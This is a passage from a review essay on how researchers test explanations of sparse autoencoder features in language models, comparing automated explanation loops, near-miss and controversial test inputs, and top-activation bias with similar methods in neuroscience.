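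Han and colleagues compared their explanations with ones in the style of Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. GPT-5 wrote both sets, so the loop was the main difference. One score measures how reliably new text written from an explanation activates the feature. The other measures how well the explanation predicts activations on held-out text. The table shows averages over ten features from each of four layers.

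| Model | New text activates the feature: Neuronpedia | New text activates the feature: SAGE | Predicts held-out text: Neuronpedia | Predicts held-out text: SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Across the three models, the first score nearly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.59. But GPT-5 accepts an explanation when the texts it writes from that explanation activate the feature, so the loop selects for almost exactly what this score measures. Held-out text is a fairer test, and the average score on it rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

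Testing only texts that should activate the feature also favours narrow explanations. Suppose a feature responded to every "n't" and GPT-5 proposed "can't" as the explanation. Every text with "can't" would activate the feature, so the explanation would pass even though it missed most of what the feature responds to. Only a text without "can't", such as one with "won't", could reveal the error.

### Near misses and competing explanations

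Texts that an explanation excludes also have to be similar to texts it covers. A football report is a useless test of "polite requests", because "requests", "emails" and "sentences with 'please'" all correctly predict that it won't activate the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore look for non-activating sentences that are similar to activating ones. They report that explanations tend to be too broad and that these harder examples expose biases in existing methods. They also divide each explanation into components and revise it in a branching tree, so a single phrase doesn't have to cover two unrelated triggers.

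Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that tests an explanation by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It then scores the explanation on seven measures, including Cohen's $d$, and uses the weakest scores to decide what to revise. One feature's first explanation was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. It left out that the text was in informal French, which all the revised explanations included.

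For another feature, an explanation about code and equations scored about as well as one about medical research. Instead of picking one, the agent reported that the feature seemed to have several meanings. With a feature like this, a loop that must end with a single explanation can keep revising without ever finding one that works.

After up to four rounds, the agent ranked a revised explanation first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages are weak evidence of how much revision helps. With four revised explanations and one original, a random ranking would put a revised one first 80% of the time, though less often for runs that stopped early. Testing the original and the final explanation on the same new texts would measure the benefit of revision better.

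### Stories written for the brain

Neuroscientists have tested explanations of brain activity in the same way. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) started with brain scans of three people who had listened to 20 hours of stories. For each voxel (a small block of brain tissue in the scan), they fitted a linear model to predict its response from a language model's internal activity. Another language model then summarized the words and short phrases with the highest predicted responses into an explanation, such as "food preparation".

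The researchers then had a language model write new stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's explanation. The same three people read the stories in the scanner. Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the other paragraphs on average. If the explanations had been useless, only about half would have done so. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels.

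Antonello and colleagues conclude that where an explanation failed, the fitted model was probably wrong about the voxel. The story was usually not the cause, because its paragraphs matched their explanations well and the fitted models predicted that the voxels would respond to those paragraphs. Explanations tended to work better when two fitted models, based on different language models, agreed about which phrases would drive the voxel.

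Written stories can also separate properties that occur together in ordinary speech. Three brain areas all respond to places, and the first stories written to drive each one drove all three. The researchers therefore looked for properties that would drive one area while suppressing the other two, and wrote stories that included one property without the others that usually accompany it. For example, a story might name locations without giving directions. Location names selectively drove one area and, less predictably, unappetizing foods drove another. Spatial positions and directions, the explanation for the third area, still drove all three.

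An attempt to separate five areas of the language network in the same way produced no story that drove one area while suppressing the others. This supports the view that the areas do similar work, but only to the extent that the method would have detected a difference if there was one.

### Testing on a digital twin

Scanner time limits how many explanations anyone can test on a brain. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) avoided this limit by testing on digital twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons from macaques. The researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and had Gemini 3.0 Pro describe the 15 that drove each neuron most. Gemini then wrote an explanation based on these descriptions, and an image generator drew new pictures from the explanation. A program rotated, resized and shifted each picture to get the strongest predicted response.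 For neurons with enough background activity to suppress, the researchers did the same with the 15 photographs that activated them least.

They counted a neuron as a success if its best picture produced a response above the 95th percentile for photographs, or below the 5th percentile when the aim was to suppress it. For comparison, they applied the same rotations and shifts to random photographs.

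| Area and aim | Success with pictures from the explanation | Success with random photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V4, drive the neuron | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, drive the neuron | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, suppress the neuron | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, suppress the neuron | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The explanations clearly contain information about what drives the simulated neurons. For V1, they also recovered the angles and stripe widths that researchers had found with gratings, although nobody had told Gemini to look for them. But the threshold is low. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs are above the 95th percentile, so an explanation could pass even if it was too vague to identify the top 15 photographs it was based on. One explanation correctly described an eye-like shape, but the pictures drawn from it didn't fully show that the neuron tolerated different background colours. Gemini wrote each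 explanation once and never revised it, so the procedure couldn't correct this.

A more basic problem with testing on a twin is that no monkey saw the new pictures. The results show that the explanations fit the twins, which may not predict the neurons' responses accurately. Lad and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only neurons whose responses the twin predicted reasonably well, but that excluded almost half of the recorded V4 neurons. They also note that similar twins have passed tests on living animals. However, in the experiment by Antonello and colleagues, the fitted models predicted that the stories would increase the voxels' responses, but ten of the 51 voxels didn't respond more.

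The parts of the procedure may also share mistakes. Gemini, the image generator and the network inside the V4 twin all learned from images that overlap heavily with ImageNet, the collection that supplied the photographs. If two properties usually occur together in those images, all three models may treat them as one, even if the neuron responds to only one of them. Random photographs can't reveal this error because they come from the same collection. Lad and colleagues suggest repeating the test with other kinds of images, such as scientific images or art, and with twins built on networks trained on different data.

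Researchers who study language models don't have this problem, because they can run every new text through the model itself. They still have to choose informative texts and interpret the results correctly.

### How well agents test their own ideas

Tan and colleagues measured how well AI agents do both. For each of 20 concepts, such as "cat" or "Portuguese", they had ten agents search an SAE's 131,072 features for the one that best represented it. The agents wrote their own test texts, saw the activations and chose a feature. The researchers then tested each chosen feature on texts the agent had never seen, including hard negatives, and compared it with a reference feature chosen by experts.

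The selectivity score is

$$100 \times \max(0,\ 2A - 1)$$

where $A$ is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it, counting ties as half. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.91 on average, and the expert reference scored 98.92. These correspond to values of $A$ of roughly 0.96 and 0.99.

The agents did much worse on steering, in which researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activity while it generates text. GPT-4o rated how strongly the concept appeared in the output on a scale from 0 to 4, and the score is the improvement over the better of two controls, as a percentage of that scale. The best score was 31.47 (about 1.3 points), from Grok 4.6, compared with 57.75 (about 2.3 points) for the experts' features. Texts written to test when a feature activates don't show whether changing that feature will change the output.

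Some agents chose good controls. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate whose activation averaged 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which produced 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which produced 24.54. Sentences about cats alone would have supported the wrong explanation, but these controls showed that the feature was responding to the letters "cat". The agent rejected it and found the experts' feature instead.

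But agents also misread the results of good tests. Opus 5, looking for a feature for Portuguese, wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. Its chosen feature had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese version and 4.50 on the English one, which should have ruled it out. The agent submitted it anyway, and the feature scored 41.7 for selectivity and zero for steering. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, tested a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. Its candidate had an activation of 70.25 on that text, but the agent called the response negligible. The feature was probably responding to the format of clinical documents.

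Other features passed the agents' own tests but failed on new texts. Three agents chose Portuguese features that were inactive on a Portuguese passage about rain but active on an English warranty statement. The inactivity on Portuguese text is a failure of sensitivity, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) studies. Writing more texts didn't guarantee better results. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 per concept and came seventh overall, while Kimi K3 wrote about 39 and came first.

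### Inputs on which explanations disagree

The "Copycat" test was informative because two explanations predicted opposite results. The feature should have been inactive if it represented cats and active if it responded to the letters. Experimenters can look for such inputs deliberately. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) developed this method to compare image-recognition networks as models of human vision.

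Ordinary images rarely distinguish such networks, because networks that perform well mostly agree on them, even when they use different cues. A network might tell pets from wild animals by the type of camera, since pet owners tend to use phones and wildlife photographers use better equipment. It would classify most photographs correctly without using any of the cues people use to recognize animals.

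Golan and colleagues searched for images that one network would confidently classify as one digit and a second network as another. For the digits 3 and 7, the simplest version of their score is

$$c(x) = \min\{p_A(3 \mid x),\ p_B(7 \mid x)\}$$

where $p_A(3 \mid x)$ is the probability that network A gives to image $x$ showing a 3. The minimum is high only if both probabilities are high. The search starts with random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. People then look at the result. They can't agree with both networks, so their answer always counts against at least one.

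The researchers made 720 such images from nine networks and showed them to 30 people, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The network that best predicted people's answers had learned what each digit looks like, rather than only how to sort images into classes. When two networks that had learned only to sort disagreed about an image, it often didn't look like any digit, so people's answers were evidence against both.

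The same score works for two explanations of a feature. Let $p_1(t)$ and $p_2(t)$ be the probabilities that the feature will activate on text $t$ according to "polite requests" and "the word 'please'". To find a text that only the first explanation says should activate the feature, a researcher can maximize

$$c(t) = \min\{p_1(t),\ 1 - p_2(t)\}$$

For "Could you please send the file?", the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.99, so the score is 0.01 and the text is nearly useless for choosing between the explanations. For "Would you be so kind as to send the file?", they might be 0.95 and 0.02, so the score is 0.95 and one measurement gives strong evidence against one of the explanations.

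This approach also works with sentences. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, nine language models predicted people's choices about equally well. When the researchers instead searched the corpus for pairs on which two models disagreed, the models differed greatly in how well they predicted the choices. For example, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand." Another model gave the sentence about rust the higher probability, and all ten people who saw the pair chose it. Editing sentences to increase the disagreement made the differences between models even larger.

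Inputs on which candidate explanations disagree can also reveal that all of them are wrong. Hosseini, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2023), in *Teasing apart the representational spaces of ANN language models*, chose 200 of 8,409 sentences to make the internal activity of seven language models differ as much as possible. They expected some of the models to predict people's brain responses to these sentences better than others. Instead, all seven predicted them poorly, even though the sentences weren't unusual and the brain responses were as reliable as in an earlier dataset. In that dataset, the models did best on sentences that they represented similarly. The equivalent for a feature would be a text on which two explanations disagree and neither predicts the size of the activation, which would suggest looking for a third explanation.

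### Shared blind spots and house style

A language model may be a poor judge of what its own explanation leaves out. In SAGE, GPT-5 proposes the explanation, writes the tests and interprets the results. If its explanation omits a possible cause, its tests may omit it too. In an example from EleutherAI, the research group behind delphi, a model testing a broad explanation might write counterexamples only with "don't stop" and miss "won't stop".

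Tests written from an explanation also tend to stay close to it. Antonello and colleagues report that their explanation for one voxel was "birthdays", but they doubt that any part of the brain is dedicated to birthdays and think social gatherings are a more likely cause. A story about a birthday party would drive the voxel in either case, so the test would seem to confirm "birthdays" even if that explanation were wrong. A story about a wedding or a crowded office party could distinguish the two explanations, but the word "birthdays" would not prompt a model to write one.

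The writer's style can cause errors too. Suppose a model tests the explanation "expressions of gratitude" with formal sentences such as "I am deeply grateful for your support." If the feature responds only to formal thanks, the explanation would pass every test despite being too broad. But if the feature responds mainly to "thx" and "ty" in chat messages, it would be inactive on all of the sentences, and the loop might reject an explanation that was nearly right. More sentences in the same style wouldn't fix either error.

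Style is a more serious problem when it differs between the two sets of texts. A model may write warm, detailed sentences when told to include gratitude and short, flat ones when told to leave it out. A feature for emotional or detailed writing would then separate the sets perfectly. Filtering out unnatural sentences with a language model may not solve this. In the experiment by Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, people generally preferred natural sentences to edited versions that language models had rated at least as probable. Current models write far better than those did, but fluent text can still differ from ordinary text in ways that affect a feature.

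Supporters can fairly reply that a writer's opinions can't change the activation, so a false explanation can still fail a test that its author expected it to pass. GPT-5 presumably expected "won't" to activate the contraction feature when it tested the broader explanation, but "won't" did not activate it. Shared blind spots mainly affect which tests a model writes and, as the Portuguese example shows, how it interprets the results. A fixed rule that rejects any feature that activates more on the control than on the target would have caught that mistake.

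The texts can also be more varied. One model can write the explanation and another the tests, though models trained on similar data may still miss the same things. To control for style, a writer can change only the target property in an existing text, or write examples of each property in several styles. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, used a language model to write text that sounds like reasoning but contains none, and reasoning written in a different style.

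Some tests should come from outside the explanation. One source is excerpts that activate a similar feature, which some corpus pipelines already use as harder tests. EleutherAI finds similar features by comparing their SAE decoder directions. If the feature for "birthdays" has a neighbour that activates on weddings, the neighbour's examples will include tests that the explanation "birthdays" would not have suggested. People wrote most of these texts for their own purposes, so most of them also aren't in the explainer's style.

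## Do the strongest responses show what a feature represents?

Most explanations start with the inputs that activate a feature most, such as the corpus texts in Han and colleagues' loop or the photographs that Lad and colleagues used. Some researchers argue that the strongest responses show most clearly what a feature is for, because weak responses may be mostly noise. Others object that the top few texts reveal little about the many weaker activations, and nothing about texts that should activate the feature but don't.

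### How well a label fits at each strength

The argument that a feature's strongest responses show what it represents relies mostly on two studies from Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a very small, one-layer language model. One feature responded to Arabic script. A program can recognise Arabic characters, so nobody had to judge whether a text fit the label.

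| Tokens | Share in Arabic script |
| --- | --- |
| All training tokens | 0.13% |
| Tokens where the feature is barely active | 25% |
| All tokens where the feature is active | 81% |
| Tokens where its activation is above 5 | 98% |

The label fits nearly all strong activations but only 25% of the weakest ones. That is still about 190 times the share of Arabic in the training text, so the weakest activations aren't pure noise.

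One of the researchers also scored samples from 11 levels of activation without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. Stronger activations fit the overall interpretation better. Although this study supplies much of the evidence for trusting strong activations, the researchers sampled every level because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one if you read just their strongest examples.

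In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activating texts for each of four features, from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the activating text). The strongest activations all matched the labels well, and the match got worse as activations weakened. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions, and a feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to repair instructions about which through-holes to use. The researchers had picked features with straightforward labels, so the results show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

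They also fixed the Golden Gate feature at ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This suggests that the label at least partly describes what the feature does, as well as what activates it. But no ordinary text produces an activation that high, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the feature does when it is weakly active.

### Why strong activations might matter more

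An SAE's decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, so an activation of 20 contributes 20 times as much to the rebuilt activity as an activation of 1. In a one-layer model, this difference carries over almost directly to the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues think strong activations also matter most in larger models, but acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for this.

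A feature can therefore look well labelled or badly labelled depending on how someone counts. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens (the numbers are invented). On 900 of them its activation is 1, and the label fits 20% of these. On the other 100 its activation is 20, and the label fits them all. Counting tokens, the label covers

$$\frac{180 + 100}{1000} = 28\%$$

Weighting each token by its activation, it covers

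$$\frac{180 \times 1 + 100 \times 20}{900 \times 1 + 100 \times 20} \approx 75\%$$

The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the Golden Gate label because, most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. It says that naming the feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues were less worried, because setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

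Whether weak activations can be ignored also depends on what other parts of the model do with them. A participant in the post's discussion gave the example of a later feature that adds the Golden Gate feature to one for positive sentiment. Someone who knows only what strong Golden Gate activations mean can't explain the later feature when the Golden Gate feature is weakly active. The discussion also includes a proposal to hide every activation below about half the maximum. This would make the labels more accurate but discard any real information in the weaker activations.

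Raising the threshold doesn't reduce false negatives. A text about the bridge that doesn't activate the feature at all will still be missed, and some texts that did activate it will no longer count.

### Texts that should activate the feature but don't

Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on texts that fit its label. They offered only a basic check, in which the Golden Gate feature responded strongly to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

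*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a way to measure this for thousands of features without using labels:

1. Collect 15 short excerpts that activate the feature: the ten strongest, and five more drawn at random in a way that favours stronger activations.
2. Have GPT-4.1-mini read them and write ten new texts with the same properties.
3. Run the new texts through the model and record the share that activate the feature, which is its sensitivity.

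The researchers applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 features they could test, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of how well an automatic explanation predicts activations. But 82 of these (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 activated on at most a fifth.

The writer might have misunderstood the examples, so the researchers had people compare new texts with a feature's real examples. The judges rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate their features as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated them. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features and not from bad writing.

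These results support using the strongest responses to tell what a feature represents more than they may seem to. About 94% of the high-scoring features activated on more than half of the new texts, which GPT-4.1-mini had based mostly on the strongest examples. But the researchers had excluded almost four in five of their original 10,000 features, because those features were too rare or stopped activating when their excerpts were shortened. Rare features and features that need a long context may well be less sensitive.

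The new texts also stay close to the examples, but a label can be much broader. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the writer's instructions made its texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this is because descriptions are sometimes too general, so a test based on the label would probably find more false negatives.

Some false negatives occur because another feature is active instead. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate feature for algebra and is trained to use as few features as possible. This is called feature absorption. Similarly, the Arabic feature was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", and another feature for Arabic script was active in exactly those places. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, possibly because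 larger SAEs have more features that can be active in place of the one being tested.

### How a perfect score can hide the misses

Huang and colleagues worked out why the neuron explanations they tested could score so well and still be wrong in both directions. GPT-4's score for each explanation used only ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strong excerpts all fit. The mistake can show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001", and if 0.1% of the corpus does, the probability of that is

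$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The explanation would therefore get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200. Huang and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence. About half of the sentences for this neuron would contain "2001", so the mistake would be obvious.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the activating texts that didn't fit the explanations may have produced only weak responses. This partly defends the view that a feature's strongest responses show what it represents. But on average, 36% of the texts that did fit the explanations produced no activation, and a higher threshold could only increase that share.

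### Scoring an explanation on the whole range

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues object to the usual practice of asking people whether a description matches the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. They instead score a description by how well the neuron's activation correlates with the presence of the described concept across all inputs.

Suppose a neuron in an image network sees 1,000 pictures. Its activation is 10 for the ten Labradors, 5 for the 90 other dogs and 0 for the remaining 900 pictures. The ten strongest pictures fit both the label "Labradors" and the label "dogs", and someone who saw only those would probably choose "Labradors". Across all 1,000 pictures, however, "dogs" fits the activations better, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.55 for "Labradors".

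The earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), compared five ways of describing neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two image networks. Checking one description against every image would have cost about $600, so for each description the researchers showed crowd workers 90 images chosen to be informative.

The best method had an average correlation of 0.19 and was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. The next best averaged 0.16. Two methods in which a language model writes the description averaged about 0.12. Their descriptions varied more in quality from neuron to neuron, and some were very accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus too much on the images that activate a neuron most strongly and produce descriptions that are too specific.

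Two of the researchers had developed both top methods, and the five methods differ in many ways besides the images they use, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from looking only at the strongest responses. All the correlations are also low, so even the best descriptions explain little of what these neurons do. Oikarinen and colleagues expect descriptions based on examples that produce strong responses to work better for SAE features, which usually respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do.

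*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), by three of the same researchers, tested the scoring methods on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. A good method should give the correct explanation a higher score than wrong ones. The paper rated the methods on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scoring by how many activating inputs fit the explanation reached 0.67, and scoring by how many fitting inputs activate the neuron reached 0.80. The first method can give a high score to an explanation that is too vague, such as "animals", which fits every picture that activates a Labrador neuron.

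### A peak that is hard to recognise

The texts that activate a feature most strongly can also show what it represents in a way that an explainer doesn't notice. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated Gurnee and colleagues' line-break study on openly available models. The researchers took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them into lines of 150 characters and averaged each feature's activation at every position in the line.

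In Llama 3.1 8B, feature 126269 has a hill-shaped tuning curve that peaks about 62 characters into the line. A feature in Gemma 2 9B peaks near character 69. In each of the three models examined, including the much older GPT-2, the 20 features whose activation varied most with position had peaks spread over almost the whole line.

T-Tech compared these curves with the features' automatic descriptions and found that the descriptions often sounded plausible but left out the role of position. They don't report how often this happened. They also used only one line width, so unlike the original study, they can't tell a feature that counts characters from one that tracks the remaining space.

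The texts that most strongly activate a feature like 126269 should share a position, but they can be about anything. A language model that looks for a common topic or word is unlikely to count characters, and could easily find an accidental similarity in the wording instead. More texts from the same peak might not help unless someone checked the position. The tuning curve makes the pattern obvious and shows how quickly the response falls on either side of the peak.

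### What suppresses a response

Some brain cells that are active even without a stimulus fire more in response to one pattern and less in response to another. Katrin Franke and colleagues call this dual-feature selectivity. A cell's best image shows only the pattern that makes it fire more. Suppose two cells normally fire ten times a second and both reach 40 for the same curved red shape. Fine green stripes reduce the first cell's rate to two but don't change the second cell's rate. Both cells have the same best image, but they would respond differently to a photograph full of green stripes.

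Lad and colleagues explained separately what drives a neuron and what suppresses it, which could capture this difference. But their explanations of suppression worked much less well in V1 than in V4. The researchers suggest that language may lack words for some of the simple patterns that suppress V1 cells.

An SAE feature can't fall below zero, which hides suppression even more thoroughly. Suppose one property of a text adds 5 to a feature's value before the ReLU step, a second property subtracts 6, and the offset is zero:

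| Text | Value before ReLU | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First property only | 5 | 5 |
| Second property only | −6 | 0 |
| Both | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The texts that activate the feature most strongly show only the first property. The second has a visible effect only when added to a text that already activates the feature.

### Do the weakest examples help?

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested whether showing weak examples as well as strong ones makes SAE features in image models easier to understand. For each of 1,000 features, they picked five pairs of new photographs that looked similar to the image model but had very different activations. They showed GPT-5.6 Terra examples for the feature and asked it to predict which photograph in each pair would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time.

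The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for features from two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

| Photographs | DINOv3: strongest only | DINOv3: strongest and weakest | SigLIP 2: strongest only | SigLIP 2: strongest and weakest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds (NABirds) | 66.3 | 73.0 | 61.0 | 67.9 |
| Birds (CUB) | 64.3 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Cars | 67.4 | 73.2 | 65.5 | 69.4 |
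| Mixed objects (ImageNet) | 74.7 | 76.9 | 71.8 | 73.5 |

Weak examples helped in all eight comparisons, by about five percentage points on average. They also improved written descriptions in a smaller test on 200 bird features. Descriptions based on the strongest images alone led to 62.9% correct predictions, compared with 67.3% for descriptions based on both the strongest and weak images.

The gains were smallest for mixed objects. One possible reason is that in a collection of birds, the photographs that activate a feature least still show birds, so they rule out "birds" as an explanation and draw attention to details such as the colour of the tail. In a mixed collection, the weakest example might be a teapot, which rules out very little. Another possible reason is that predictions for mixed objects were more accurate to begin with. If the first reason is right, random inactive texts would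 help little with language model features, and near misses would help much more.

Weak examples didn't remove all the ambiguity. For one feature, the strong and weak photographs suggested a response to pale tail feathers, but also possibly to the bird's pose or whether it was flying. Gu and colleagues then changed the feature's activation inside the model and turned the result back into an image. Increasing the activation made the tail whiter. Adding such images to the strong and weak examples improved predictions in seven of the eight comparisons, by at most 1.8 points. The test used only pairs with a large difference in activation, so it doesn't show whether any of these examples help people predict moderate responses.

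### What would settle it for one feature

To check whether a particular feature's strongest responses are a good guide to what it represents, a researcher could sample texts from every level of activation, including zero. Someone who can't see the activations would then judge which texts fit the feature's label. The researcher should report both the share of texts that fit at each level and the share weighted by activation, since the two can be as far apart as 28% and 75%.

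The researcher would also need texts that fit the label, collected without using the feature's activations. If many of these texts don't activate the feature, the researcher would next check whether a related feature is active on them instead. If one is, the label might be accurate for the group of features but too broad for any one of them.

Switching off only the weak activations would show whether they matter. If the model's predictions barely change on a wide range of texts, the researcher can reasonably ignore weak activations when explaining those predictions. Bricken and colleagues ran a related test by switching off the Arabic feature. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic script both where the feature had been most active and where it had been about half as active, so the label also described how the feature helped the model at activations well below its peak.

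How much of this is necessary depends on the claim. To claim that text is a harmful request whenever the feature is strongly active, we only need the label to be accurate at high activations. A safety monitor meant to catch every harmful request also needs the feature to activate on all of them, which the strongest examples can't establish. Checking this is also much harder than checking the Arabic label, because no simple program can identify all harmful requests.

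## Does an explanation found with one kind of input hold for another?

A safety monitor based on a feature has to work on text that its designers never tried. If an explanation found with one kind of input holds for every other kind, researchers can use whichever inputs are easiest to use, and the debate over natural versus artificial stimuli matters little. If it doesn't, each explanation describes only how a cell or feature responds to a particular set of stimuli. "Responds to vertical lines" would then describe only how a cell responds to gratings, and a feature's label would describe only how it responds to web text.

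### Two receptive fields for one cell

Neuroscientists have tested this by estimating the same cell's receptive field from two kinds of image. In 2004, David, Vinje and Gallant reported that V1 receptive fields estimated from natural scenes differed from those estimated from gratings. In *How Stimulus Statistics Affect The Receptive Fields of V1 Cells*, Almasi, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed anaesthetised cats 72,000 natural scenes and 72,000 images of random noise, matched for overall contrast, in alternating blocks. They fitted a model in which several filters contribute to a cell's firing, and used held-out data to decide how many filters each cell needed.

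Natural scenes revealed about twice as many filters as noise did. Among the cells with estimates from both kinds of input, 78% had more filters with natural scenes and 8% had more with noise. The cells also fired more to natural scenes, but Almasi and colleagues report that the higher firing didn't account for the extra filters.

For most cells, testing with noise correctly revealed some of what the cell responded to but missed the rest. The researchers removed the part of each noise filter that no combination of the cell's natural-scene filters could reproduce, then checked how well the model predicted responses to new noise. For 90% of cells, the predictions were not significantly worse.

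Almasi and colleagues give three reasons why such estimates can differ. A regularity in the stimuli may appear in the fitted model as a property of the cell. The cell may adapt, and so work differently during natural scenes. Or the cell may stay the same, but one set of stimuli may contain too few examples of something the cell responds to.

They chose a fitting method that should avoid the first problem, and they favour adaptation as the explanation. But their measurements also suggest a shortage of examples. The output of one typical filter varied about 3.5 times as widely with natural scenes as with noise. Suppose a filter affects the cell only when its output is more than three standard deviations above the average for noise. If the outputs follow a bell curve, this happens about 97 times in 72,000 noise images. It happens about 14,000 times in the same number of natural scenes, where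 the spread is 3.5 times as wide. The outputs for natural scenes don't follow a bell curve, but the gap would still be very large.

A language model's weights stay the same from one text to the next, so it can't adapt in the way a cell might. But an explanation found with one kind of text can still fail for another, either because it was based on too few examples or because the context differs. Every message in a chat, for example, follows formatting markers that web pages don't have.

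### The same test in the retina

Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, measured how much worse a model's spatial filter performs on a kind of stimulus it wasn't fitted to. They recorded from 172 cells in the retinas of marmosets (small monkeys) and fitted one model to each cell's responses to noise and another to its responses to natural movies. Each model's spatial filter had a centre and an opposing surround. To test a filter on the other stimulus, they kept it fixed and refitted only the model's timing and output curve.

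The table shows the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses when the filter came from the same kind of stimulus it was tested on, and how much the correlation fell when the filter came from the other kind.

| Cell type | Predicting noise: filter from noise | Loss with filter from movies | Predicting movies: filter from movies | Loss with filter from noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
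| OFF midget | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Large OFF | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Predictions were always worse when filters were fitted to one kind of stimulus and tested on the other, but most of the losses on movies were small. Filters fitted to noise generally did better on movies than filters fitted to movies did on noise, although earlier work in V1 had found the opposite. So neither kind of stimulus is always the safer choice, and which is better seems to depend on the cells and the model.

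All four cell types had stronger surrounds with movies than with noise, and the midget cells also had larger centres. Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt. They considered another explanation, that movies might just constrain the filters less tightly, but argued against it because the noise filters lacked a surround, which these cells are known to have. They think the cells don't use the surround during noise.

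That is plausible, but noise also drives a surround weakly. Suppose a surround spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over 100 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the pixels vary independently, they mostly cancel, and the surround's output has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If all 100 pixels have the same brightness, as in a patch of sky, the output's standard deviation is 1. Even a surround that never changed would therefore be much harder to measure with noise. Vystrčilová and colleagues acknowledge that showing the same third stimulus in both conditions would have helped to separate real changes in the cells from differences in measurement.

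### A good score on photographs and a basic error

An explanation can also predict responses to natural images well and still be wrong about something simple. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, found an example in a standard model of human vision. The model had been tuned to predict people's ratings of how badly distortions such as compression artefacts spoiled a large set of photographs.

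The model uses filters like those of V1, and each filter's response is divided by the activity of others. In simplified form,

$$r_i = \frac{e_i}{b + \sum_j h_{ij}\,e_j}$$

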